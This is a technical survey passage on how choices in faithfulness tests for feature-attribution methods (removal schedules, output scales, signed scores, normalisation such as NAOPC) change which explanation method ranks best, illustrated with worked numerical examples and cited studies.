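Suppose a model outputs 1 on an input with four features, and two attribution methods rank the features differently. After one, two, three and four features are deleted, the output is 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 0 with method A's ranking, and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with method B's. Lower values in the table are better.

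| What the test averages | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only k = 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | A |
| Only k = 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | B |
| k = 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.30 | 0.25 | B |
| k = 1, 2 (stopping halfway) | 0.40 | 0.45 | A |
| k = 1, 2, 4 (doubling each time) | 0.27 | 0.30 | A |
| k = 2, 4 (two features per step) | 0.20 | 0.10 | B |

### Why curves cross

Curves can cross because the best single feature to remove may not belong to the best pair. One example is f = 0.7 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0. Features 1 and 2 are redundant, so removing either alone changes nothing. The best single removal is feature 3, which lowers the output to 0.7, but the best pair is features 1 and 2, which lowers it to 0.3. No ranking is therefore best at both k = 1 and k = 2. The ranking 3, 1, 2 gives outputs of 0.7, 0.7 and 0 (mean 0.467), while 1, 2, 3 gives 1, 0.3 and 0 (mean 0.433).

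Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) prove the corresponding condition for insertion in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*. If the best set of n features to keep is always contained in the best set of n + 1, one ranking is best at every n. They concede that this condition is unrealistic for many models, but point out that anyone who presents a single importance map implicitly assumes it. The alternative would be a different map for each n.

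Samek and colleagues report uneven curves in their review of explanation methods, where they ran pixel flipping on two image classifiers and filled the gaps with simple inpainting. With Integrated Gradients, the class output fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off, whereas with occlusion and LRP it fell steadily until the evidence for the class was gone. In a photograph of a Greater Swiss Mountain dog, flipping the 10% of pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients destroyed most of the class score, though the picture looked almost intact. They conclude that the method had found the pixels to which the network is most sensitive but not the whole relevant pattern. Flipping those pixels had in effect created an adversarial example, an input altered slightly in a way that misleads the network.

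A test that stops after removing a few per cent of the pixels rewards this behaviour more than a longer test does. It is not obvious which test is right. The network does react to those pixels, so an explanation that marks them is accurate about the network's sensitivity, even if it is a poor guide to what makes the image a picture of a dog.

### Top-k cut-offs and uneven grids

A single cut-off takes the least computation because it needs only one altered input per metric. DeYoung and colleagues, who matched k to the length of the human-marked evidence, acknowledge that they have to pick some threshold to turn scores into a rationale. Their choice makes a test of faithfulness depend on how much text annotators mark. If a model relies on three words where annotators marked twenty, removing the other seventeen gives little information about the explanation.

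Their alternative, averaging over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens, avoids a single threshold but gives early removals more weight, because the five levels count equally although they are unevenly spaced. Three of them lie within the first 10% of tokens removed, a stretch that would get a fifth of the weight in an ordinary area under the curve from 0 to 50%. If each token contributed a fixed amount to the output, tokens in the top 1% would count at all five levels, the next 4% at four, and so on down to the bottom half, which would never count.

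Under this weighting, method A beats method B, whereas B won on the even grid of four steps. Suppose each of the four features is a block of 25 tokens in a 100-token text, and the output changes linearly as a block's tokens are removed. At the five levels, the remaining output is 0.976, 0.88, 0.76, 0.52 and 0.4 for A (mean 0.707), and 0.988, 0.94, 0.88, 0.76 and 0.2 for B (mean 0.754). With the formula DeYoung and colleagues use, which also counts the untouched text, the AOPC is 0.244 for A and 0.205 for B.

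They chose percentages to make datasets with very different text lengths comparable. The film reviews average 774 tokens, so the top 1% is about eight tokens. The sentence pairs in e-SNLI, another of their datasets, average 16 tokens, so the top 1% is about a sixth of a token. The software removes either one token or none at that level, depending on how it rounds.

Giving extra weight to early removals is defensible, because readers mostly look at the top few words and because a text with half its words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on. Evenly spaced removal steps are just as defensible if the explanation is supposed to rank every word.

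### Step size

Smaller steps take more computation. Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, note that the computation needed for deletion grows in proportion to the number of steps, because the model must run once per step. Removing the pixels of a 224 × 224 photograph one at a time takes 50,176 runs for each explanation. Removing many pixels at once avoids most of these runs. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, use ten steps for the whole image.

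If the output never rises as features are removed, the distortion that a coarse grid can cause in a comparison of two explanations is bounded. Let R be the total fall in output from the full input to the pure baseline. A mean over L equal steps lies below the mean over single-feature steps by at most R/L, because the output within a step stays between its values at the two ends. R is the same for both explanations, so a gap between them wider than R/L cannot come from the step size. With R = 1, this bound is 0.1 for ten steps and 0.01 for a hundred. Smaller gaps could close or reverse on a finer grid. Real curves sometimes rise, which weakens the guarantee.

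Experiments suggest that a moderate number of steps is enough to train an explainer. *Learn to Rank* (2026) trains a network to produce explanations that score well on deletion and insertion, with both areas approximated by 4, 8, 16 or 32 evenly spaced steps. Results improved up to 16 steps and barely changed at 32. Møller and colleagues draw the removal levels at random during training, which gives the correct area on average. The faithfulness score of their explainer for ResNet-50 rose from 0.520 with one level per image to 0.607 with six and 0.617 with eight. In both cases the errors average out over many training images, so neither result shows that 16 steps are enough to distinguish two methods with similar scores in a test.

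### Pixels, segments and tokens

The size of the unit removed is a separate choice from the size of the step, because a step that removes 1% of an image can remove scattered pixels or one solid patch. Removing a single pixel usually has little effect on the model's output, since neighbouring pixels carry nearly the same information, but removing hundreds of carefully chosen pixels can have a large effect, as in the dog photograph.

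Gevaert and colleagues explain how this can reverse a ranking. One of their metrics divides the image into about 100 segments that follow its colours and edges, then removes whole segments. An explanation that finds the few most disruptive pixels may do well on ordinary deletion and badly on this metric, while one that finds the right regions but not the right pixels may do better on the segment metric. They suggest that the segment version may favour less noisy explanations that are easier to read. Readability is a reason to want such explanations, but it isn't evidence that they are more faithful.

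In one metric, *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) alters patches of the image instead of random sets of pixels. It warns that any way of altering the input brings its own bias, and therefore presents its scores as faithfulness under one image-specific protocol.

Attribution methods have their own units, and the choice of units can matter more than the formula a method is named for. Pihlgren and Främling split several methods into parts and tested over 300 combinations of those parts on 1,000 photographs and three networks. They scored the results by symmetric relevance gain, in percentage points. They first used a 7 × 7 grid with one score per square. Switching to segments that followed the image, with a score for each pixel, raised the average by 2.7 to 3.8 points for LIME, SHAP, RISE and a related method. With the segments fixed, switching between these four methods' formulas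 changed the average by at most 1.4 points. A paper that compares LIME with RISE in their original implementations may therefore mostly be measuring the effect of their different segments.

Part of the gain from scoring each pixel may come from breaking ties. When every pixel in a square has the same score and a removal step ends partway through the square, the software removes an arbitrary subset of its pixels in that step.

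Text raises the same problem, because language models often split a word into several tokens. If a model reads "unhelpful" as "un" and "helpful", deleting the first token reverses the word's meaning instead of removing it. Deleting whole words avoids this but requires a rule for combining token scores, and a sum favours long words more than an average does. The usual procedure suits explanations made of feature groups even less. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which builds models whose predictions are explained by such groups, finds the standard insertion and deletion metrics problematic for these explanations and adapts both to groups.

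### Where to stop

Many evaluators stop early to avoid testing the model on badly damaged inputs. Gevaert and colleagues stop deletion at 15% of the pixels for this reason. *EvalAttAI* (2023) removes pixels in steps of 5% up to 45%, and restores them in the same steps for insertion. Stopping early also ends the equivalence between insertion and removal in least-relevant-first order. If both stop at 45%, removal only produces images that are at least 55% intact, while insertion only produces images that are at least 55% baseline, the kind of unfamiliar input that stopping early was meant to avoid.

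Another option is to stop when the predicted class changes and count the features removed, with fewer being better. Gevaert and colleagues call this the minimal subset. They argue that removing pixels might hardly affect the output for the original class while sharply raising the output for another, which a curve of the original class's output alone would miss. Removing features one at a time takes a lot of computation. The count is minimal only for a given ranking, since a different ranking might change the class with fewer features. If the model assigns the pure baseline to the original class, the prediction may never change.

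The number of classes can affect which explanation wins. With two classes, the prediction changes when the probability of the original class drops below 0.5. This happens after removing one feature with method A and two with method B, so A wins. With a thousand classes, 0.4 can still be the highest probability. If no other class rises above 0.3 until the original class falls below 0.3, A needs to remove all four features and B still needs to remove only two, so B wins.

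Møller and colleagues report two tests that rank RISE and Integrated Gradients differently, which seems to be due to the tests' baselines rather than the stopping rule. On ConvNeXt, an image classifier, the prediction changed after an average of 43.8% of the input was removed with RISE and 53.2% with Integrated Gradients, so RISE did better. Integrated Gradients did better on insertion area minus deletion area, with 0.332 against 0.253. The first test used zeros as the baseline, whereas the second used blur for insertion and zeros for deletion. When the second test used zeros for both, RISE led there too, with 0.267 against 0.191.

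### Explanations that keep different amounts of the input

Fixing k at least ensures that the same amount is removed for every explanation. Without such a rule, longer rationales tend to score better on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness just because they are longer. A rationale that contains the entire text explains nothing, yet it has a perfect sufficiency of zero, and removing it takes away everything the model could have used.

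Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a less visible form of this problem in two metrics for language models, Soft-NS and Soft-NC, which Zhao and Shan introduced in 2024. These metrics need no cut-off, because they treat each attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score and otherwise sets its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. Soft-NC does the reverse and removes tokens with that probability. Both then measure the distance Δ between the model's original probabilities for the next token and its new ones:

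Soft-NS = max(0, Δ(blank) − Δ(kept)) / Δ(blank) and Soft-NC = Δ(removed) / Δ(blank),

where "blank" is an input with every embedding at zero. Higher is better on both, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

The expected number of tokens kept under Soft-NS is the sum of the scores. A method that gives generally high scores therefore keeps more of the text, which helps the model whether or not the scores are accurate. Huang and Chan show this effect on IMDb film reviews with the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method, and Value Zeroing scores each token by the effect of zeroing its representation.

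| Method | Words kept on average | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Saliency | 21 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores ranked second among the eight methods tested. The evidence of bias is weaker for Soft-NC. Random scores got 0.005 on that metric, the same as Integrated Gradients, despite removing more than four times as many words.

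Huang and Chan correct the bias by raising every score to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that the average becomes a target π. The order of the tokens stays the same. For example, the scores (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) average 0.5 and keep 1.5 of three tokens on average, while their squares (0.81, 0.25, 0.01) average 0.36 and keep 1.07. At a target of π = 0.5, both sets become (0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and get the same result. The method requires some spread in the scores. If half of them are zero, no positive power can raise the average above one half.

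They tested nine methods, including random scores, on Llama and the 7-billion-parameter Mistral. The five datasets covered sentiment, yes-or-no questions and open-ended writing. They set π to 19 values from 0.05 to 0.95, averaged 15 random draws at each, and took the area under the curve. With retention controlled, random scores fell to last place under the corrected Soft-NS on the IMDb reviews for both models, and also came last on average over the five datasets. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama, random scores were again last on average but beat three methods on IMDb.

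No method clearly led on the corrected Soft-NS. Grad-ELLM had the best average on the corrected Soft-NC for both smaller models, but this is weak evidence that it is the most faithful. On one model, its lead came entirely from the yes-or-no questions, and it ranks fourth on average across the other four datasets. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM combines based on its results on these same metrics, while most competing methods ran with default settings. On the corrected Soft-NC, random scores still beat three real methods on average on one model and two on the other, and they ranked first on one sentiment dataset.

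Evaluators who control the amount retained must still choose which amounts to test. On a set of single-sentence film reviews, most methods beat random scores on the corrected Soft-NS only when the model kept between 50 and 65% of the tokens. An evaluator who tested only shorter selections, the kind people usually read as explanations, would have found most of these methods no better than random scores.

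## Output scales, averaging and normalisation

After choosing a baseline and a removal schedule, an evaluator has a series of altered inputs for each explanation and the model's output on each input. To turn these outputs into a single score, the evaluator must decide which output to use, how to combine the values and what to divide them by.

Suppose a model sorts images into two classes. It computes a raw score z, the logit, and converts it into the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) of the original class. An evaluator deletes the top-ranked features of two images. The resulting logits are 5 and −6 with method A's ranking, and −0.2 for both images with method B's. Lower is better in every row of the table.

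| What the test reads | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit | −0.5 | −0.2 | A |
| Mean logarithm of the probability | −3.0 | −0.8 | A |
| Mean probability | 0.50 | 0.45 | B |
| Images still in the original class | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | B |

B does better on the first image and A on the second, in both logits and probabilities. The averages give opposite rankings because the two scales weight the images differently. In logits, A's lead on the second image (5.8) is larger than B's lead on the first (5.2). In probabilities, A's lead (0.45) is smaller than B's (0.54), because the conversion shrinks differences between very high or very low logits.

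### Logits, probabilities and changes of class

A fall in the logit from 10 to 5 lowers the probability by less than 0.01, so removing half of the evidence behind a confident prediction barely changes a score based on probabilities. A fall from −3 to −6 also barely changes the probability, but it lowers a mean logit as much as a fall from 3 to 0 does, even though the model already predicted against the class.

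Metrics that count label changes ignore how much the model's confidence changes. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) describes tests for text that remove a number of tokens and count how often the predicted label changes. With two classes, a drop in the predicted class's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 counts as a change, but a drop from 0.99 to 0.51 does not.

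A metric can also use the model's accuracy, as *EvalAttAI* does in its deletion test. Accuracy compares the prediction with the true label, so it can rise when a removal corrects a mistake. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, found that accuracy and probability can give different impressions of the same rationales. They ran the language model RoBERTa on only the words or sentences that human annotators had marked. The probability of the original prediction fell by about 0.15 on both MultiRC, a set of questions about short passages, and SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, but accuracy rose on MultiRC and fell on SST.

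Some metrics read every output at once. Soft-NS and Soft-NC, the two language-model metrics that Huang and Chan corrected, use the Hellinger distance between the old and new probabilities of all possible next tokens:

Δ = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √pᵢ′)².

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and a removal changes these to 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the distance is 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test that measures only the first token's probability would record no change.

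### When the logit and the probability move in opposite directions

Most classifiers compute one logit per class. A softmax then exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so every probability depends on every logit. Removing features can therefore lower a class's logit but raise its probability, even on a single input.

| Input | Cat logit | Dog logit | Probability of cat |
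|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Without feature 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Without feature 2 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.50 |

A test on the cat logit ranks feature 1 as more important, since removing it lowers the logit by 1, while removing feature 2 lowers it by 0.5. A test on the cat probability ranks feature 2 as more important and treats feature 1 as evidence against a cat.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, call a feature like feature 1 a weak positive contributor. If the feature adds ξ to the class's own logit and ξ′ to another class's, the condition is

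1 < e^ξ < average of e^ξ′ over the other classes,

with each class weighted by its probability. In the example, ξ is 1 and ξ′ is 2, so the condition reads 1 < 2.7 < 7.4. They prove that such a feature contributes positively to the logit and negatively to the probability. This is a property of the model, so it would arise even with a perfect attribution method.

Another objection to logits is that they have no fixed zero. Adding the same number to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For this reason, *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses the probability in its flipping test of language models, although the original test used the logit. The added number can vary with the input. If the cat-and-dog model adds 1 to both logits whenever feature 2 is present, every probability stays the same, but removing feature 2 now lowers the cat logit from 5 to 3.5, while removing feature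 1 lowers it only from 5 to 4. The logit test now ranks feature 2 first, reversing the ranking it gave for the original model, even though the two models behave identically.

*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same weakness in Grad-CAM. The experiment altered an image classifier so that activity in one corner of a late layer shifted all the logits by the same amount, which left the probabilities unchanged. Heatmaps that should have located a football were badly distorted when computed from the logit but unchanged when computed from the probability.

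An evaluator can avoid the problem by subtracting the mean of all the logits or by using the difference between two of them, since a shift common to all the logits cancels in both cases. The single logit in the two-image example is already such a difference, so the lack of a fixed zero did not cause the reversal there. After either correction, the evaluator still has to decide whether to average logits or probabilities.

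*Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods* (2024) computes deletion and insertion on logits because the softmax makes each class's score depend on the scores of all the others. A change in the evidence for a dog would then alter the score for a cat, which is unhelpful when measuring how much evidence for a cat a region contains. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues for probabilities because the training loss compares them with the correct labels, and even the version of the loss that takes logits as input applies a softmax internally. This argument is strong when an explanation is supposed to show why the model chose one class over the others, but weaker when the aim is to find everything that activates one class.

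The choice between logits and probabilities seems to affect explanations more than it affects tests. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) scored attributions both by the relative change in the logit and by the relative change in the probability, and found that methods performed consistently across the two. But methods in the Grad-CAM family did better when they explained probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients along a path did better when they explained logits.

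In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) also found that explanations depend on which form of the output they explain. Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to a language model's answers to 120 factual questions and varied only whether the method explained the logit, the probability or the log probability. The resulting rankings of the prompt's tokens correlated with one another at only 0.47 to 0.62. Nguyen therefore proposes that a faithfulness test should measure the same score that the explanation explains. This rule works for a single method, but if one method explains logits and another explains probabilities, no single score can match both. *Every Component Is a Lookup* deals with this by having all methods explain the same score, a centred logit, but its test measures the probability, which departs from Nguyen's rule.

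Generated answers usually have several tokens, so scoring them requires another average. Nguyen sums the log probabilities of an answer's tokens, which gives the log probability of the whole answer. The test removes parts of the prompt and rescores the original answer, because letting the model write a new one would measure something different. Suppose the two tokens of an answer have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 after removal by method A, and 0.3 and 0.3 after removal by method B. Lower scores are better, so B does better on mean token probability (0.30 against 0.455), but A does better on the probability of the whole answer (0.009 against 0.09).

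### Area or correlation

Deletion and insertion use attribution scores only to rank the features. Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022), in *Metrics for saliency map evaluation of deep learning explanation methods*, illustrate this with four versions of one heatmap, from diffuse to sharply focused. The versions look different but rank the pixels identically, so each metric gives them all the same score.

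To take the sizes of the scores into account, Gomez and colleagues keep the same removal procedure but compute a correlation instead of an area. At each step they record how far the output fell and the attribution score of the region just removed, then correlate the two lists. An explanation does well if the falls in output are proportional to the attribution scores.

The two summaries can disagree, as they do for the model f = 0.5a + 0.3b + 0.2c with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0.

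| Scores given to a, b and c | Mean output under deletion (lower is better) | Correlation with the falls (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.233 | 0.77 |
| 0.50, 0.24, 0.26 | 0.267 | 0.92 |

The scores in the top row rank the features correctly but greatly overstate b's contribution. The scores in the bottom row reverse the order of b and c, but each is close to the feature's true contribution.

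Gomez and colleagues' results show the same disagreement for six methods of explaining a ResNet-50 that identifies birds. Grad-CAM++ had the best deletion area at 0.0161, and RISE came fourth with 0.0279. RISE had the highest deletion correlation at 0.57, while the other five scored between 0.31 and 0.36. This may be because RISE's scores are themselves averages of the model's output. The correlation was slightly negative for all six methods when the test restored pixels instead of removing them. Gomez and colleagues caution that these low values do not make the methods bad, because the methods were not designed to produce proportional scores.

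Of the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues rewrote in a common form, seven average their results over the altered inputs. The exception, faithfulness correlation, removes random fixed-size sets of features and correlates the fall in output with the sum of the removed features' scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves this correlation unchanged, but it would make the result much worse on infidelity, one of the seven, which averages the squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change. The correlation is undefined if all the scores, or all the changes in output, are equal.

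### Signed and absolute scores

Many attribution methods give negative scores to features that count against the class. An evaluator can rank features by signed score, which puts the negative ones last, or by absolute value, which puts a strongly negative feature near the top. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* (2023) uses the signed order for methods that produce signs, on the expectation that the output will rise when the test removes features that count against the class. *EvalAttAI* ranks pixels by the absolute value of their scores.

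Let f = 3x₁ − 2.5x₂ + x₃, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0. Method P returns the exact contributions 3, −2.5 and 1, while method Q returns 1, 0.5 and 2. Removing features in P's signed order (1, 3, 2) gives outputs of −1.5, −2.5 and 0, with a mean of −1.33. Removing them in P's absolute order (1, 2, 3) gives −1.5, 1 and 0, with a mean of −0.17. Q's order is 3, 1, 2 for both signed and absolute scores, and its mean is −0.67. Since a lower mean is better, P beats Q with signed scores but loses with absolute ones, even though P's explanation is exactly right.

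Removing pixels in signed order suits a deletion test that tracks the output for one class, but it causes problems in ROAR, which retrains the network after removing pixels. Cai and colleagues point out that strongly negative pixels often lie on the object, because they are evidence for a similar class. Signed removal leaves these pixels in place, and the retrained network learns to recognise the object from them. An attribution method that finds evidence both for and against a class then looks worse than it is.

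Three schemes were compared on an example that used Integrated Gradients and removed 90% of the pixels. Removing pixels in order of the absolute size of their attributions left the retrained network 6% less accurate than removing them at random, as one would expect of a good explanation. Retraining on the top-ranked pixels gave over 20% higher accuracy than ROAR, which retrains on the pixels left after the top-ranked ones are removed. Across three small image datasets, gradient saliency, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random under ROAR, and their ranking changed with the dataset. When the new network was trained on the top-ranked pixels instead, Integrated Gradients ranked first on all three datasets.

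Cai and colleagues take this last result as support for their scheme, since theory led them to expect Integrated Gradients to win. That reasoning is partly circular, because it uses the expected winner to validate the test. Integrated Gradients also used the same baseline as the removal procedure, an advantage the other two methods lacked. The leak through negative pixels is more convincing evidence, because it follows from the order of removal alone.

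### Dividing by a reference output

An output of 0.4 after removal means little without the output on the unaltered input, and the simplest correction is to divide by that original output. *Feature Perturbation Augmentation* does this with logits and then averages the resulting curves over all 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. For any one input, the divisor is the same for every explanation, so a positive divisor leaves their ranking unchanged. But logits can be negative, and a negative divisor reverses the ranking. *Every Component Is a Lookup* reports that GPT-2's raw logit for its target token is around −100. If one removal lowers such a logit to −120 and another lowers it to −105, the ratios are 1.2 and 1.05, and the weaker removal gets the better (lower) deletion score.

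Gomez and colleagues divide each deletion curve by its own maximum, so the divisor depends on the explanation. Suppose the original probability is 0.5. Explanation A leads to outputs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 (mean 0.20), and explanation B leads to 0.9, 0 and 0 (mean 0.30). Including the untouched image, the maxima are 0.5 and 0.9, so the normalised means are 0.40 for A and 0.33 for B. B now gets the better (lower) score because removing its top-ranked feature made the model much more confident, although a deletion test is meant to reward features whose removal lowers confidence.

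Carton and colleagues chose a reference that reflects what the model does with no information. Write f(∅) for the probability of the original class on an empty text. The null difference is f(x) − f(∅), the most that the input as a whole contributes to the prediction. Dividing by it gives

Normalised comprehensiveness = [f(x) − f(x∖R)] / [f(x) − f(∅)],

Normalised sufficiency = [f(x_R) − f(∅)] / [f(x) − f(∅)].

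On both, a rationale that contains the whole text scores 1, and an empty one scores 0.

The need for normalisation was clearest on WikiAttack, a set of Wikipedia comments in which annotators marked personal attacks. Comments without an attack have an empty or nearly empty rationale. The model predicted "no attack" even for an empty text, so one harmless comment with an empty rationale had a sufficiency of 0.971, where 1 is perfect. Normalisation lowered the no-attack class's sufficiency to barely above that of an empty rationale. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, comprehensiveness had differed greatly between supported and refuted claims, and normalisation removed most of that gap. The gaps between classes on film reviews and MultiRC remained, so the model's prediction for an empty text could not explain them.

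Carton and colleagues also replace negative falls with zero and clip the normalised scores to the range from 0 to 1. They report that their unnormalised results look much the same without the first step. That step can still affect a comparison with chance. If removing random words raises the output by 0.1 half of the time and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise, the mean fall is 0, but replacing the negative falls with zero raises the mean to 0.05.

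The null difference corrects for a model's default answer, but it cannot correct for how the model spreads its reliance over the features, which also affects the scores an explanation can reach.

### Normalized AOPC

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models of four features, all set to 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄ and f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄.

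Both models output 1 on the full input and 0 when every feature is gone, so the null difference is 1 for both. In each case the perfect attribution is simply the list of weights. Removing the features of f₁ in the right order (4, 2, 1, 3) lowers the output by 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 in total after each step, which averages 0.75. For f₂, the falls are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which averages 0.90. Two perfect explanations thus get different AOPC scores because f₂ concentrates its reliance on one feature. (Edin and colleagues leave the untouched input out of the average.)

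Interactions between features have an even larger effect. Edin and colleagues add a model that needs only one feature of each pair,

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄),

and a model f₄ that replaces "or" with "and", so that it needs both. The table gives the lowest and highest AOPC that any ordering of the features can reach.

| Model | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, reliance spread out | 0.50 | 0.75 |
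| f₂, reliance concentrated | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f₃, either feature of a pair is enough | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f₄, both features of a pair are necessary | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible explanation of f₄ scores higher than the best possible explanation of f₃.

Comparing each score with that of a random explanation, as *EvalAttAI* does, would still leave a large difference between the models. Random orderings average 0.625 for both f₁ and f₂, and the perfect explanations improve on that by 0.125 for f₁ and 0.275 for f₂.

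Normalized AOPC instead places a score between the limits for that model and that input. With L for the lower limit and U for the upper one,

NAOPC = (AOPC − L) / (U − L).

This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The printed equation subtracts U in the numerator, which would lower every score by 1. A perfect explanation now scores 1 for all four models. The formula also separates explanations with the same AOPC. Removing the features of f₁ in the order 2, 4, 1, 3 and those of f₂ in the order 2, 3, 4, 1 both give an AOPC of 0.725. The ordering for f₁ swaps two features of similar weight and has a normalised score of 0.90, while the ordering for f₂ puts a minor feature ahead of the dominant one and has a score of 0.68.

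Edin and colleagues find the exact limits by computing the AOPC of every possible ordering. A text with N features has N! orderings, which is about 479 million for 12 features, the longest texts they tried this on. Many orderings share the same altered inputs, so a program that stores the model's output for each input would need only 2¹² = 4,096 model runs for such a text, though that number doubles with every added feature.

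For longer texts they use beam search, which builds up good orderings one feature at a time:

1. Start with an empty ordering.
2. Extend every ordering in the current set by each feature not yet in it, run the model with those features masked, and add the fall in output to the ordering's running total.
3. Keep the B orderings with the highest totals, where B is the beam size, and discard the others.
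4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the orderings contain every feature, then divide the best total by N to get the upper limit.
5. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals, to get the lower limit.

The beam search starts with a beam size of 1 and doubles it until the limits barely change twice in a row. A beam that is too narrow can miss the true limit. In the model f = 0.7 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.3x₃, where features 1 and 2 are redundant, a beam of 1 starts with feature 3 and ends with an upper limit of 0.533. The ordering 1, 2, 3 reaches 0.567, so an explanation with that ordering would get a normalised score of 1.33, above the intended maximum of 1. A beam of 2 finds the true limit.

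The search takes about B × N² model runs per text, compared with N for plain AOPC. With 100 features and a beam of 5, it takes 50,000 runs instead of 100. On one high-end graphics processor, this took about a minute with BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model, and texts of 512 tokens took about ten minutes each. All attribution methods can use the same limits, so the search runs only once per model and text. A beam of 5 was enough on most datasets, but the models for AG-News, a collection of short news items, needed a beam of 1,000. Edin and colleagues suspect that these models change their output only when several particular words are removed together, which would fit the example above.

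A normalised score of 1 is best only by the standard of the deletion test. The search looks for the sequence of removals that changes the output most. Cai and colleagues cite later work by Wang and Wang in which sequences optimised this way no longer reflected how the model behaves. An explanation might therefore score well below 1 because the search found a combination of masked words that disrupts the model's output without reflecting how it behaves.

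### Effects on the rankings of models and methods

Edin and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on twelve language models covering four architectures and five datasets. They used 1,000 texts from each dataset, or 400 for SST2, and replaced removed tokens with the model's mask token where it had one. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit of AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but poor for the second.

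They then compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's τ. "Sufficiency" here is the AOPC for removal in least-relevant-first order.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
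| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The rankings of models often changed a great deal, with τ as low as 0.25 on AG-News. However, only three of the twelve models were trained on AG-News, and with three models a single swap of neighbours lowers τ from 1 to 0.33. The general result does not depend on this figure, because the limits differ between models by construction. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers at leading conferences and journals that compare unnormalised AOPC across models, often to claim that a new way of training makes models easier to explain. *EvalAttAI* is one of them. The published scores do not establish those claims, though they may still be true.

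Normalisation does not remove every difference between models that is unrelated to the explanations. Carton and colleagues found that human rationales had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa than for much simpler and less accurate models in five of their six datasets. They also found that normalised scores kept fluctuating from one round of training to the next after the model's accuracy had settled.

The rankings of methods within a model changed much less, with τ between 0.81 and 0.99. With eight methods, a τ of 0.81 means that two or three of the 28 pairs changed order. Edin and colleagues describe this pattern as consistent across datasets, but for sufficiency on SNLI, the ranking of methods changed more than the ranking of models.

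They conclude that normalisation preserves the ranking of methods within a model, and they advise evaluators to skip it when comparing methods but not models. In their discussion of limitations, they caution that they tested too few models, tasks and datasets to rule out exceptions.

### Means of ratios and ratios of means

Normalising scores on a single input can't change how the methods rank, because it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number. When normalised scores are averaged over several inputs, the ranking can change because the divisor may differ between inputs. For example, if the limits are 0 and 0.2 on one text and 0 and 0.8 on another, scores on the first are divided by 0.2 and scores on the second by 0.8.

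| | Method A | Method B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC on text 1 (limits 0 and 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.05 | A |
| AOPC on text 2 (limits 0 and 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.60 | B |
| Mean AOPC | 0.30 | 0.325 | B |
| Normalised score on text 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | A |
| Normalised score on text 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | B |
| Mean normalised score | 0.75 | 0.50 | A |

With the same model, texts and explanations, B has the better mean AOPC but A has the better mean normalised score. Normalising each text before averaging divides the difference between A and B on that text by the distance between the text's limits. The same difference in AOPC therefore counts four times as much on text 1, where the distance is 0.2, as on text 2, where it is 0.8.

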